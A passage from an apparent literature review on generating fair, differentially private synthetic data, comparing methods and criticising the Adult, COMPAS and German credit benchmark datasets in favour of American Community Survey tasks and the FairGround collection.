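PreFair and the generators of Golob and colleagues combine fairness and privacy by choosing which links a private model may contain. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues, 2025) instead enforces independence on a learned encoding, as Golob and colleagues describe it. The Hilbert-Schmidt criterion measures how strongly two sets of variables depend on each other, including in ways a simple correlation would miss. Rényi differential privacy is a variant of differential privacy that makes it easier to add up the privacy lost over many training steps. This approach needs no causal graph, but it gives the publisher no list of links to inspect. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested only corrections made after private data had been generated, so their preference for post-processing does not extend to generators that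 pursue both aims in training.

### The trouble with Adult and COMPAS

The opposite rankings on Adult and COMPAS show that a test on two datasets can settle little. COMPAS is also a weak test of how much predictive power a method loses by making data fairer, because there is less to lose. Golob and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.697 on COMPAS with real training data, against 0.863 on Adult. Cruz and Hardt refused to use COMPAS because other researchers had found measurement bias in it and features that reveal the outcome. They also rejected the small German credit dataset, which dates from the 1970s and has coding errors that make it impossible to recover a person's sex.

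Frances Ding and colleagues published a replacement for Adult in 2021, with five prediction tasks based on the American Community Survey. The income task has 1.6 million records in the 2018 data, while Adult has 49,000. Users can choose the income threshold. For Utah, Angelozzi and Arcolezi set it at the median, about $38,000, so a classifier that predicts everyone earns less than the threshold is right half the time, compared with three quarters of the time on Adult.

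Even with newer data, Narla had to leave out the survey column that compares family income with the poverty line, because it contains the income a model is supposed to predict. Narla's eight evaluations also use only seven independent sources because one file of law school records appears twice. FairGround, a collection of datasets for fairness research that Simson and colleagues released in 2025, now offers a wider choice.

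Even a bigger census file does not record lenders' or employers' decisions about applicants. Its tasks concern income, employment, health insurance, commuting and moving house. To test whether fair data can correct biased decisions, researchers need records of such decisions, preferably with a second, more trustworthy outcome for each person, as in the school data that *ABCFair* used.
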